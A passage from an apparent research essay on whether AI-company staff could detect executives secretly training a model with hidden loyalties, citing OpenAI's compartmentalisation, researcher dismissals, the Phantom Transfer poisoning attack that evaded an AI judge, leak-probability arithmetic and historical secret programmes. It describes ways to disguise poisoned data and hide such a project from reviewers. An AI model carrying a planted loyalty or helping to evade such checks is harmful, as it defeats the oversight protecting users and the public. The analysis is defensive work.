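Banerjee and Aarne therefore want separate teams to build different parts of the filter, so that no insider understands all of it. They admit in a footnote that this division makes people less productive and concentrates power among the few researchers who know how the filtering works.

### Tenting at OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had started to compartmentalise its important projects, a practice known as "information tenting". According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), this walls off code, data and even conversations between teams. OpenAI had begun tightening its rules in the summer of 2024, and went further after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI suspected had been trained on ChatGPT's output. OpenAI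 said it was not responding to any specific breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

The best-known tent covered o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI developed under the codename Strawberry. McKay writes in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that only employees with clearance for the project could discuss it in shared office spaces. Fingerprint scanners controlled entry to some areas, and the company kept its most sensitive technology on offline computers. Scanners can't control who joins a conversation, so the rule about talking presumably relied on team members knowing which colleagues had clearance. An engineer outside the tent who asked a friend on the project about Strawberry would have got no answer and had no reason to find that odd.

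An unnamed person told the Financial Times that at first "you either had everything or nothing", and that the company later told more people what they needed to know without giving them access to other projects. The later system is a better way to run a company, but it may make a power grab harder to notice, because fewer people can compare one project with another than when some had "everything". City AM reports that the system separates even senior staff from one another.

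The secrecy around o1 was also temporary, because OpenAI wanted to sell the model and eventually had to release it. Employees outside the project could then see roughly what their colleagues had been doing. If a company never intends to release a system, its other employees may never get that chance.

Other people who know OpenAI well say it was too open. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their jobs. Some staff had complained to top leaders and the board for years that security was too lax. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its shared code repository doesn't contain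 the model weights.

These accounts fit together if OpenAI was an open company with a few closed projects in it. An employee looking for a leader's secret work could then have read a great deal of code, but probably not the secret project's own code, since sensitive work is normally kept in a separate repository. She might still have found traces where the project used shared tools. According to the Reuters report, an intruder can now use AI agents to search a very large codebase, and an employee could use them the same way. But OpenAI is becoming less open. In August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, the executive in charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

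### The three dismissals

In September 2026 OpenAI's security team called three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. A week later the company fired all three in simultaneous meetings. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. OpenAI had opened a leak investigation after The Information claimed on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, formerly of Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker and asked to see Balesni's messages with him on the encrypted app Signal. Greenblatt denies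 giving confidential information to reporters.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement to NPR, included in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it added that they did so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It had not approved the use of Signal, but said this wasn't the only reason for the firings. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints a note in which the company's research leaders refer to "a significant breach of trust" and say they have never fired anyone for raising concerns. They give no details, saying OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

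The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and received no written explanation. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He says his superiors told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, and he objects that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it first. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake, and reported it at once. A spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

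The evidence is confidential, so outsiders can't tell which account is right, and most OpenAI employees probably can't either. Neither account suggests that the company's leaders were seeking illegitimate power. The episode matters here because of where the researchers ran into trouble. They had noticed that new model designs might make it harder for people to read a model's reasoning, and they could say so inside the company. Balesni posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal for keeping that reasoning readable in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist. He discussed his own version of the proposal with a board member and a senior executive.

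The dispute was over contact with people outside the company. An employee with one piece of evidence against her chief executive would want to check it with someone he didn't control, but rules against helping rival companies would make that risky. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. He is a party to the dispute, but he is also someone they might confide in.

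In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo entitled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", in which he argued that the company was easy to infiltrate. He shared it with some board members after OpenAI was hacked that year. According to his account, reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, the company gave him an official warning for this. When OpenAI later fired him, he says, it told him that the memo was why it was not just warning him again. The main official reason was that he had leaked information in a document he shared with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner wanted more secrecy, so OpenAI can hardly have fired him for opposing it. If his account is accurate, OpenAI punished him for taking a security problem to the people whose job was to supervise its leaders.

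### Reading and changing

Researchers who worry about power grabs also want to restrict access to AI systems. Stix and colleagues recommend that a company write a policy stating who may use each internal system and for what. Selected staff with security clearance, such as security researchers, would have full access, while product and sales teams might have little or none. Permissions would narrow as the systems became more capable. Some of those with full access could be AI systems, so the group might include very few people. An independent board would choose its members, though Stix and colleagues concede that a company may overrule or disband the board.

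Davidson and colleagues' proposal to split a model's development between teams would also limit what honest staff can see. Suppose one team chooses the training data, another runs the training and a third tests the result. An engineer on the first team finds some strange examples about the chief executive, and a tester notices that the finished model is oddly reluctant to criticise him. Either observation could be a fluke, and neither person knows about the other's. Without these divisions, one employee might have seen both, but one employee could also have planted the examples and then altered the test.

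How much honest staff lose when teams are closed depends partly on whether they would recognise poisoned data if they saw it. Banerjee and Aarne describe *Phantom Transfer*, an attack in which researchers disguised poisoned training examples. The researchers told an AI judge exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for, but the judge still failed to filter the examples out. This makes it less likely that a safety researcher could expose a plot by insisting on reading a suspicious batch of data. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, teams with access to the training data did find a model's hidden objective, but nobody had disguised the data by this method. If a plotter did, controlling who may add data would be a better protection than letting more people read it.

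Companies restrict what employees can read mostly to prevent theft. Information security treats protecting secrets (confidentiality) and preventing unauthorized changes (integrity) as separate problems. To protect integrity, Banerjee and Aarne propose that several people approve any change to a dataset, that the company keep logs nobody can alter, and that it regularly compare the model in use with the approved version. These measures don't restrict reading, so a company could let everyone who works on a model read its training data and the record of changes, while allowing nobody to make a change alone. The divided control that Davidson and colleagues call for therefore doesn't necessarily require employees to know less.

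The distinction has exceptions, since anyone who can read a data filter can learn to get past it. But an employee would learn little about her leaders' intentions from many of the things a thief wants most. She could not learn whom the model serves by looking at its weights, for example. She would learn far more from the instructions the model follows, the stated purpose of each stage of its training, and the list of people who may use a version without guardrails. Some of this would help an attacker, but a rival company would probably pay much less for it than for the weights. Anthropic has made a similar distinction for outsiders. According to Hindustan Times, it gave METR's staff "employee-like access" and told its employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures.

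Secrecy about architectures is harder to justify, however. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed were worried about designs that would let a model do more of its reasoning where people can't read it. A model's secret loyalty might show in its written reasoning, among other places. Employees who aren't allowed to know how a model is built can't tell whether their company is giving up that chance to detect one.

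### Who is kept out

A closed team protects a company against its leaders only if it also keeps the leaders out. The team that tests models for hidden aims has good reason to keep some of its tests secret, since a plotter who has read them can train a model to pass them. But if the chief executive can see the tests on request, the secrecy keeps them from honest staff and doesn't protect against a plot by the chief executive.

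Banerjee and Aarne think that senior leaders can often get past such barriers. Leaders may have the authority to override security controls, can explain unusual access as a business need, and may influence the people who review it. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents for the danger of unaccountable power at the top of a company. These cases show that executives can run long frauds, but they are weaker evidence about access controls.

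*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards that hold against malicious actors "either internal or external". Read literally, "internal" includes the chief executive, but the people who run the safeguards work for him. In September, OpenAI's security team could ask employees to unlock their phones. Employees have no comparable way to examine an executive's messages, and it would be strange to give them one.

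Davidson and colleagues want information security that binds senior executives too. For that to work, a security engineer must be able to refuse the chief executive without losing her job. If a second person must approve each change but the chief executive can dismiss that person, the rule may only slow him down. It would bind him more firmly if the approver were somebody he couldn't dismiss, such as an independent director.

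Employees outside a closed project can't judge its contents, but they may be able to find out who controls access to it. They can ask whether the chief executive had to apply for access like anyone else, and whether anyone on the access list answers to someone other than him. In the hypothetical security project, the head of security was himself a member, so everyone who could approve or question the work depended on the chief executive.

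The advice to limit access does not include a minimum number of people. Cutting the number with access from a hundred to ten, or from ten to three, reduces the risk of theft. But if the threat is the chief executive, cuts beyond some point increase the risk, because they remove the last people who could testify against him. A company worried about both dangers would set a minimum as well as a maximum, and reserve some of the places for people he cannot remove. One of them might be an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's.

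## How many people a hidden project needs, and how long they keep quiet

People who expect staff to notice a power grab and people who expect them to see nothing disagree first about how many people a hidden project needs. In Davidson's reassuring picture, hundreds of employees work on a model, while Kastner describes a chief executive who needs only an AI assistant. A short calculation shows how much the chance of exposure depends on that number and on the chance that any one insider talks, which neither side has measured.

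### The arithmetic of leaks

Take a project with N insiders, each with the same chance p of exposing it in any given year. The chance that one of them keeps quiet for a year is 1 − p. If they act independently, the chance that all N keep quiet for t years is 1 − p multiplied by itself Nt times, so the chance of exposure is

1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

If each person independently has a 5% chance of exposing the project in a given year, ten people have about a 40% chance of exposing it within a year, and 100 people about 99%. The risk depends on total person-years, so five people over two years are as likely to expose it as ten people over one. Exposure becomes more likely than not after about 13.5 person-years.

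The 5% is only a round number, and it combines the chances that an insider understands what the project is for, decides to tell someone, and has enough proof to be believed. If only one insider in five understands the purpose, p falls to 1% on average, and ten people have about a 10% chance of exposing the project in a year instead of 40%. A leader can therefore add people at little risk as long as those people never learn the purpose, which is how secret defence programmes could employ so many people.

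In the hypothetical security project, at least two researchers knew what the training data was for. If each has a 5% chance of exposing the project in a given year, the chance that at least one of two does so is about 10% within a year and 26% within three. Researchers who resign still count, because they could expose it after leaving.

The formula leaves out everyone outside the project. If 100 colleagues handle some trace of it, and each has a 0.5% chance a year of working out what it means and proving it, together they have a 39% chance a year of exposing the project. That is about the same as for ten insiders who each have a 5% chance a year of exposing it. But the calculation assumes that the colleagues judge independently. If all 100 have heard the same cover explanation and found it reasonable, they will probably all make the same mistake.

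### Grimes's three secrets

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate p from history. He wanted to show that people could not have kept quiet for long about a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer. He used three secrets that had come out:

- PRISM, the US National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users, which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013.
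- The Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials studied Black men with syphilis and withheld penicillin after it had proved to be a cure. Peter Buxtun exposed it in 1972.
- Unsound forensic science at the FBI, which Frederic Whitehurst, who worked there, exposed in 1998.

Grimes assumed that each secret had reached at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out, and solved for p. He counted nearly everyone who might have known, a choice meant to favor the conspirators. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff over six years, which gives a p of about four in a million. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people over 25 years, gives nearly the same figure. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives about one in 4,000, 60 times higher.

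He then applied the lowest figure to the conspiracy theories. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak had known of a faked landing, the chance of exposure would have passed 95% in less than four years. For a conspiracy of 22,000 people at two public health bodies, that would have taken about 35 years. Grimes calculated that 2,531 people could keep the chance of exposure below 5% for five years, and that 125 people could do so for a century. His paper is well known as an argument that large conspiracies fail, but it also suggests that a project of five people could stay secret for a long time. Grimes thought that secrets probably last because few people know them, not because those people are unusually discreet.

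His formula differs slightly from the simple one. He worked out the chance of at least one leak in a year and used it as the average number of leaks per year. That average can never exceed one, so in his model exposure takes at least three years to become 95% likely, even if hundreds of thousands of people know. With the simple formula, exposure of the NASA hoax becomes 95% likely in less than two years. For a few people and a p this small, the two formulas agree.

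### The correction and the critics

Three days after publication, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that Grimes's curves for shrinking groups eventually went down. As conspirators died, the chance that the secret had already come out appeared to fall, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the equation that March. For a single event whose conspirators die off over time, the group size at which exposure within ten years becomes more than 5% likely rose from about 650 to about 1,328. Grimes said his conclusions stood because they concerned groups of constant size, and the journal's handling editor agreed.

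That defence is sound but limited. Martin Robbins, who joined the discussion, raised the more damaging objection that nobody can derive a general p from three cases whose results differ by a factor of more than 50. The economist Richard Tol also thought three observations were too few to support any conclusion.

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen published the fullest criticism in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), objecting that an institution's size is a poor guide to how many people know its secrets. Grimes acknowledged that he was probably overcounting. He did so deliberately, because a higher count made p smaller and his case against large conspiracies harder to prove. For a small project, the same choice is misleading. Only 28 FBI agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the forensic scandal. If they alone had known, Grimes's method would give a p of about 0.44%, some 18 times his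 figure for that case.

| Yearly chance per insider | Five insiders, one year | Five insiders, ten years | 100 insiders, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (illustration) | 23% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.44% (FBI case, 28 insiders) | 2% | 20% | 36% |
| 0.0245% (Grimes, highest) | 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.0004% (Grimes, lowest) | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.04% |

The first row assumes a high p. PRISM would fit a p of 5% only if two or three people had known about it. But the insiders in these cases mostly worked for the state on something their superiors approved of, and an engineer whose chief executive asks for help seizing power might be far more likely to talk.

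Hagen is also right that a leak may not expose anything. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged that it was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data. Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, who had worked at the agency, also tried to raise the alarm. Little changed until Snowden came forward with proof. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and Buxtun tried repeatedly before he succeeded. Grimes's p therefore measures how often insiders succeed in exposing a secret. People inside these institutions had recognised the wrongdoing years earlier, which is more encouraging than his numbers about whether staff would notice.

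None of the three men who finally succeeded had taken part in the wrongdoing. The philosopher M Dentith used this to criticise Grimes's model, which is about conspirators who talk. Hagen replies that the three did work inside the institutions. That may be more useful for an AI company, because it suggests that colleagues near a project can expose it even if nobody on it will. But all three men could get evidence. Medical journals had published the Tuskegee research, for example. An engineer who can see only the size of a training job has much less evidence.

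Hagen objects that Tuskegee lasted 40 years, not 25, because officials deceived the men from 1932. This matters less than he thinks, since using 40 years would lower Grimes's most generous estimate of p, the yearly chance that any one person exposes the secret, by only about a third. Hagen also argues that this single precedent means no one can safely dismiss a conspiracy theory of similar size and age. But by Grimes's own figures, 6,700 people would have about one chance in three of keeping a secret for 40 years, so the precedent doesn't contradict his model.

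### Secrets that never came out

All three cases are secrets that were exposed. They don't show how many others were kept, so an estimate of p based on them could be too high. If a hundred projects of ten people each ran for six years, and ten were exposed near the end, the true p would be a little under 0.2% a year. Someone who knew only about those ten, and assumed as Grimes did that each had reached an even chance of exposure, would calculate about 1.1%, more than six times too high.

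Grimes accepted that this bias might exist but thought his other assumptions more than made up for it. Counting 30,000 insiders lowers p and ignoring successful secrets raises it, but nobody knows the net effect because nobody can count the successes. Hagen, citing another philosopher, David Coady, adds that a conspiracy may need to stay secret only until it has achieved its aim. A plot exposed two years after the company deployed its secretly loyal model would count as a failure in Grimes's data, though it might already have given the plotters what they wanted.

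### Insiders are not drawn at random

The formula assumes that insiders are all equally likely to leak and that they act independently. A leader who wants to hide something picks people he trusts, which lowers p. Their behaviour is also linked, because one person chose them all and may have chosen well or badly.

If half of all plotters judge character well and recruit people with a 0.1% yearly chance of talking, while the other half recruit people with a 9.9% chance, the average is still 5%. But among groups of 100, only about 55% would be exposed within a year, not the 99% the formula predicts, because nearly all the badly chosen groups leak while about nine in ten of the well-chosen ones stay secret. For a given average, any such difference between groups makes exposure less likely. So when one person picks everyone, adding people protects a company less than the formula suggests.

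Insiders also watch each other after they join, and each may stay silent because the others do, like the officers in Singh's book. But one person's resignation may lead others to speak up by showing them that their doubts are not unusual.

### How small a technical team can be now

The clearest evidence on team size comes from a software project unrelated to any power grab. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner rewrote Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew it well would have needed a year. He did it in 11 days with up to about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at once, at a cost of about $165,000 at public prices. If his estimate is right, this cut the human time needed roughly a hundredfold.

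The work ran in loops in which one copy of Claude wrote a piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the fixes. Sumner read a lot of the code and watched the process, but he couldn't check a million new lines himself. Human review of every line would have required many more people, each a potential witness, but the code was good enough to use without it. Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which supports Sumner's account that the new code was already in use. Sumner says that apart from a faster start, "barely anyone noticed".

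The job suited AI agents unusually well. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, so the agents could find out at once whether the new code behaved like the old, and they were translating an existing program rather than designing a new one. Even so, 19 known faults got through, which the team later fixed. Sumner had also written the first version of Bun, and he noticed when Claude misread an instruction to make the code compile and left out the parts that failed. A chief executive would probably need someone with that kind of knowledge, so the minimum would be two people. The work was not secret, and a planning document ended up on Hacker News, a public forum. Anthropic, Sumner's employer, owns Bun and sells the model that did the work, so it has an interest in the story.

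OpenAI's evidence is broader but less dramatic. The company said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, as a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction". It also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If an agent-workday equals a human workday, ten people could do the work of 41. If each person had a 5% chance of exposing the project in a given year, cutting the staff from 41 to ten would lower the yearly chance of exposure from 88% to 40%.

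The figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than its measures of agent use suggest, and says people still choose the priorities and judge the results. According to Fortune (2026), a few researchers use many agents comfortably, while most use them sparingly.

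Fortune also reports that several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours, where they helped researchers with technical problems, because agents now do much of that work. This smaller change may matter more to a plotter, because a researcher on a closed project who once had to describe a failed training run to a specialist can now ask an agent. The project has as many insiders as before, but the specialist never hears about the run.

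Anthropic's own estimates are the best check on the Bun story. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the company's claim and adds that human review has become the bottleneck. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says that in August the company did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. If that held for a closed project, a job that once took ten people a year would still need more than five people. The Decoder describes Anthropic's scenario of a possible future in which 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

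Gains from coding agents range from less than twofold to a hundredfold, depending largely on how easily a machine can check the work. A backdoor is fairly easy to test automatically, so one expert with agents might manage much of the work. A flexible loyalty would probably take more people because it is closer to open research, where people still have to judge the results. No company has published a test of how small a team could build either. These figures cover only technical work. A hidden project also needs someone to grant access, approve spending and get its data into the main training run, and coding agents don't replace those people unless the company also automates their jobs.

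Faster work also shortens the time insiders must keep quiet. If two researchers need six months to prepare the data and get it into a model, they must keep the secret for one person-year in total. Even if each has a 5% chance per year of exposing the plot, the chance that either does so in those six months is only 5%, and most of the chance of catching it would come from colleagues outside the project.

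## What secret defence programmes hid from the people working in them

If colleagues outside a project are the people most likely to catch a small, quick plot, it matters how easily leaders can keep them from noticing it. The American military has worked for decades on hiding projects from colleagues outside them, and much of its method is public. So are the histories of three US government secrets: the building of the atomic bomb, the Iran–Contra affair of the 1980s, and the surveillance programme that President George W. Bush authorised in 2001. The two later cases resemble a leadership power grab more closely than an ordinary military secret does, because officials hid their actions from other officials who would probably have tried to stop them.

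### How a special access programme works

US officials classify military secrets at levels such as Secret and Top Secret, and nobody may read them without a clearance, which the government grants after investigating the person's background. When the Department of Defense thinks those protections are too weak, it can put the information in a special access programme. The department's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) requires officials to limit access to the smallest number of people necessary. Each person must have the right clearance and a valid need to know, and must contribute to the programme's work or oversight.

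A newcomer can join a special access programme only if someone already in it nominates her. According to the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), the nominator explains to the official who approves access why she needs to know about the programme and what she would contribute. She has to accept that she may face a random lie-detector test. She is read in once she has been briefed on the programme and has signed a non-disclosure agreement.

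The US Department of Defense admits that an "acknowledged" programme exists but keeps its technology and methods secret. It won't confirm to anybody without access that an "unacknowledged" programme exists. The Federation of American Scientists, which studies government secrecy, cites a nuclear rocket project called Timber Wind as a programme that was once unacknowledged. A "waived" programme is an unacknowledged one that the Secretary of Defense has also exempted from the usual reports to Congress.

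Someone on an acknowledged programme can tell a friend at work that she isn't free to discuss it. On an unacknowledged programme, that answer would reveal too much, so she needs a cover explanation. The department publishes very little about these explanations. Its 2024 instruction mentions that some contractors have "formalized cover protections" but doesn't describe them.

The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) requires every programme to have a plan for controlling the small clues that could give it away. The plan must cover financial information, manufacturing, subcontractors, the supply chain and testing, where they apply. Officials may also restrict unclassified information that would reveal a sensitive link to a programme, and they protect the number of people involved.

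Accountants and engineers at an AI company would depend on similar clues. In the hypothetical security project, nobody had disguised the reserved chips or the budget line, because the label "security research" already explained them. A more careful chief executive could split the cost between two departments and run the training job under the name of a real product test.

Congress is the main outside check on these programmes. Under section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, officials must notify the defence committees of both houses and wait 30 days before starting one. The section also provides for yearly reports describing each programme, its milestones and its cost, although a note in the Code lists that duty as having ended in December 2021. When the Secretary of Defense waives part of a report, he must give the omitted information and his reasons to the chairman and the senior minority-party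 member of each committee. The Federation of American Scientists, describing an earlier version of the Defense Department's rules, counted eight members of Congress who might learn of a waived programme. The department's 2024 instruction also allows the committees' staff directors and a designated security manager to be told.

Eight people is very few, but half of them belong to the party that doesn't control their chamber, and the Secretary can't dismiss any of them. A chief executive has to deal with similarly independent people only if some sit on his board.

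The department also has internal checks. A senior official must keep each programme's work within its approved scope, and a central office keeps a single record of everyone with access. Employees who suspect fraud or abuse can report it without asking their managers, and every programme facility must display the contact details. However, they must report only through the special channels that the security director provides, and a contractor's employee may not give programme material to Congress unless the director of the central office approves.

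These arrangements are better suited to catching a dishonest programme manager than a dishonest Secretary of Defense, because the Secretary or his deputy approves programmes that protect new kinds of secret and decides whether any other members of Congress may see the waived ones.

### The Manhattan Project

The project to build the atomic bomb predates these rules and was far bigger than anything a company could hide, employing more than 100,000 people at its peak. The senior managers and the physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, knew what they were making, but most of the workforce did not. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women turned knobs to keep needles in the right place on the control panels of machines that separated uranium. Many of them found out what the machines did only after President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August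 1945.

These workers could see new towns behind fences, enormous plants, and guards who discouraged questions. They knew they were doing secret war work, which was a true but incomplete explanation for what they saw. A chief executive could hide a model's secret loyalty in the same way from people who only keep the machines running, but not from whoever prepares the training data by hand, because that person has to know whom the model should favour.

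The American public knew nothing about the atomic bomb for about three years, until its own government announced it. But some insiders who understood the project did talk. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both physicists at Los Alamos, separately passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, which had its own reasons to keep them secret. An insider who leaks to a competitor or a foreign service does not warn the public or her own colleagues.

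In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission and concluded, without an informant, that they were probably working on a bomb. Researchers at an AI company might similarly notice that a colleague had stopped talking about a promising idea, but they would learn from this only that the work had become secret.

In 1943, two years before he became president, Harry Truman led a Senate committee that investigated waste in war spending, and he asked about one of the Manhattan Project's plants. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked him to leave it alone. Truman had the authority to pursue the matter, but he dropped it because he trusted Stimson and the country was at war. An auditor who trusts her chief executive might drop an inquiry for much the same reason.

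People who knew a project's purpose did not always expose it either. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up, he left quietly, and the project continued. If an AI project's purpose changed halfway through, an employee who noticed might also leave quietly, and there would be one fewer witness inside the company.

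### Iran–Contra

In the mid-1980s, officials on the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the US president, secretly sold weapons to Iran, partly in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. They passed some of the proceeds to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, although Congress had forbidden US intelligence agencies to fund the rebels' war. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the council's staff, ran much of the operation with help from private businessmen.

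The core group was small, and many other people saw part of what it was doing. Some CIA officers helped with the arms shipments. The secretaries of state and defence knew enough about the sales to argue against them, but by their own accounts they did not know that money was going to the rebels. Pilots and suppliers knew about their own flights and cargoes. Each group could tell that it was part of something secret, but secrecy was common in that line of work.

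In 1985 newspapers reported that North was in contact with the rebels, and congressional committee leaders asked the White House whether his work was legal. Robert McFarlane, the president's national security adviser, assured them that his staff was obeying the law. He later pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress.

This is a problem for Davidson's advice that employees should insist on positive confirmation that nobody could have planted a secret loyalty. Members of Congress asked for confirmation, and a senior official gave it. A reassurance from the people under suspicion is worth little unless someone else can check the records behind it. But Davidson wanted employees to base their confirmation on what they know of the company's systems, and Congress had no comparable knowledge of North's operation.

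The arms sales stayed hidden for a little over a year, and the full extent of the support for the rebels stayed hidden for about two years. In October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and captured a crew member, Eugene Hasenfus, who talked about the flights. In November a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales. Both disclosures came from people outside the White House's control. Justice Department lawyers then searched North's files and, although he had been shredding documents, found a memo that mentioned sending the proceeds to the rebels. Without the captured crew member and the magazine report, the lawyers would have had no reason to open the files.

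North relied on private companies and on a White House staff that normally gives advice rather than running operations, instead of setting up a special access programme with a list of members. This kept the work away from the agencies that Congress watched most closely. A chief executive could likewise avoid creating a closed project by giving the job to his personal office or to a firm owned by a friend, and then there would be no access list for a suspicious employee to ask about.

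### The surveillance programme of 2001

Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept messages into and out of the United States without a court order if it had a reasonable basis to link one party to al-Qaeda. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally required an order from a special court for such surveillance. Bush renewed the authorisation about every 45 days.

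Congress later ordered the agencies' inspectors general, their internal watchdogs, to investigate. Their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) draws on interviews with about 200 people, although several central figures declined to be interviewed or did not reply. Only a classified version gives the number of people who were granted access to the programme. The Justice Department's inspector general released part of that version years later, after The New York Times sued for it.

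When the first authorisation arrived, Michael Hayden, the agency's director, gathered 80 to 90 people in a conference room and explained what the president had approved. He told them they would do exactly that and "not one photon or electron more". Unlike the operators at Oak Ridge, these employees knew what they were doing, but they were poorly placed to judge whether the president had the power to order it.

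They could rely on the signature of the attorney general, John Ashcroft, who certified each authorisation as lawful, though no law required him to. Alberto Gonzales, then the president's chief lawyer, told investigators that the agency was doing something it had not done before and that it was important to assure it of Ashcroft's approval. The private companies that cooperated needed the same assurance. He also said that, for "purely political considerations", the approval would be useful if Congress or an inspector general ever reviewed the programme. Hayden said the signature assured him that the White House and the Justice Department had reviewed it.

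#### One lawyer

There was very little review behind the signature. According to Gonzales, Bush personally decided whether anyone other than operational staff could be told about the programme. Until May 2003, only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI had been told. They were Ashcroft, who approved the first authorisation on the day he learned of the programme; James Baker, the department's counsel for intelligence policy; and John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on what the law allows. Yoo alone wrote the opinions that said the programme was legal, and he finished the first one that directly addressed it after the president had authorised it.

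Yoo's own supervisor, Jay Bybee, was not on the list. He told investigators that he was "surprised" and "a little disappointed" to learn from the news that Yoo had worked on the programme. Lawyers in that office normally review each other's opinions closely, but nobody there could review Yoo's. The White House refused Ashcroft's request to admit his deputy and his chief of staff to the programme.

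Outside this group, people saw fragments that looked like normal work:

- CIA analysts wrote regular assessments of the terrorist threat, at first without knowing that the White House was using them to justify renewing the programme. The CIA director's chief of staff added a final paragraph, which he recalled first getting from a senior White House official.
- FBI agents received leads without being told where they came from, and some complained that the leads lacked detail.
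- Of the judges on the surveillance court, only the presiding judge knew about the programme.
- Prosecutors in terrorism cases must disclose certain evidence to defendants. None of them knew that the programme might have produced such evidence until the middle of 2004.

The analysts' position is the closest to that of staff at an AI company. They wrote honest assessments and had every reason to think them useful, but however careful they were, they could not have learned from their own work that a president was relying on it to bypass a court. A safety researcher could similarly write a fair report on a model's persuasive abilities without knowing that an executive was using the report to choose a model for his own campaign. Later analysts at another agency did know the purpose of their assessments, and understood that identifying a threat would probably lead to renewal. They nicknamed their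 reports the "scary memos", but they still regarded the threat as real, and the inspectors general found their process reasonable.

The agency's own lawyers and inspector general also monitored the programme, and sampled files to see whether analysts had good grounds for choosing their targets. The inspectors general report that these reviews found no intentional misuse. That is good evidence that staff followed the president's instructions. But the legal problems were in some of the instructions themselves, and checking whether employees follow an approved plan will seldom reveal a fault in the approval. An AI company that compared a closed project's activity with what the chief executive had authorised could likewise find nothing wrong.

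Some members of Congress also knew about the programme. Hayden and his successor, sometimes with colleagues, gave 17 briefings before it became public, the first in October 2001. Hayden said that nobody at his briefings ever suggested stopping it. The members heard about the programme mainly from people who ran it or wanted it to continue. In March 2004, the White House called congressional leaders to an emergency meeting about its dispute with the Justice Department but invited nobody from the department. Gonzales recalled a consensus that the programme should continue, but three members who attended later denied this.

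#### New readers

Yoo's departure from the Justice Department in May 2003 did more to uncover the problems than any inspection. The White House chose Patrick Philbin to take over his role, and by August Philbin had begun raising concerns with Ashcroft. In October Jack Goldsmith replaced Bybee, and Philbin persuaded the vice president's lawyer to give Goldsmith access to the programme.

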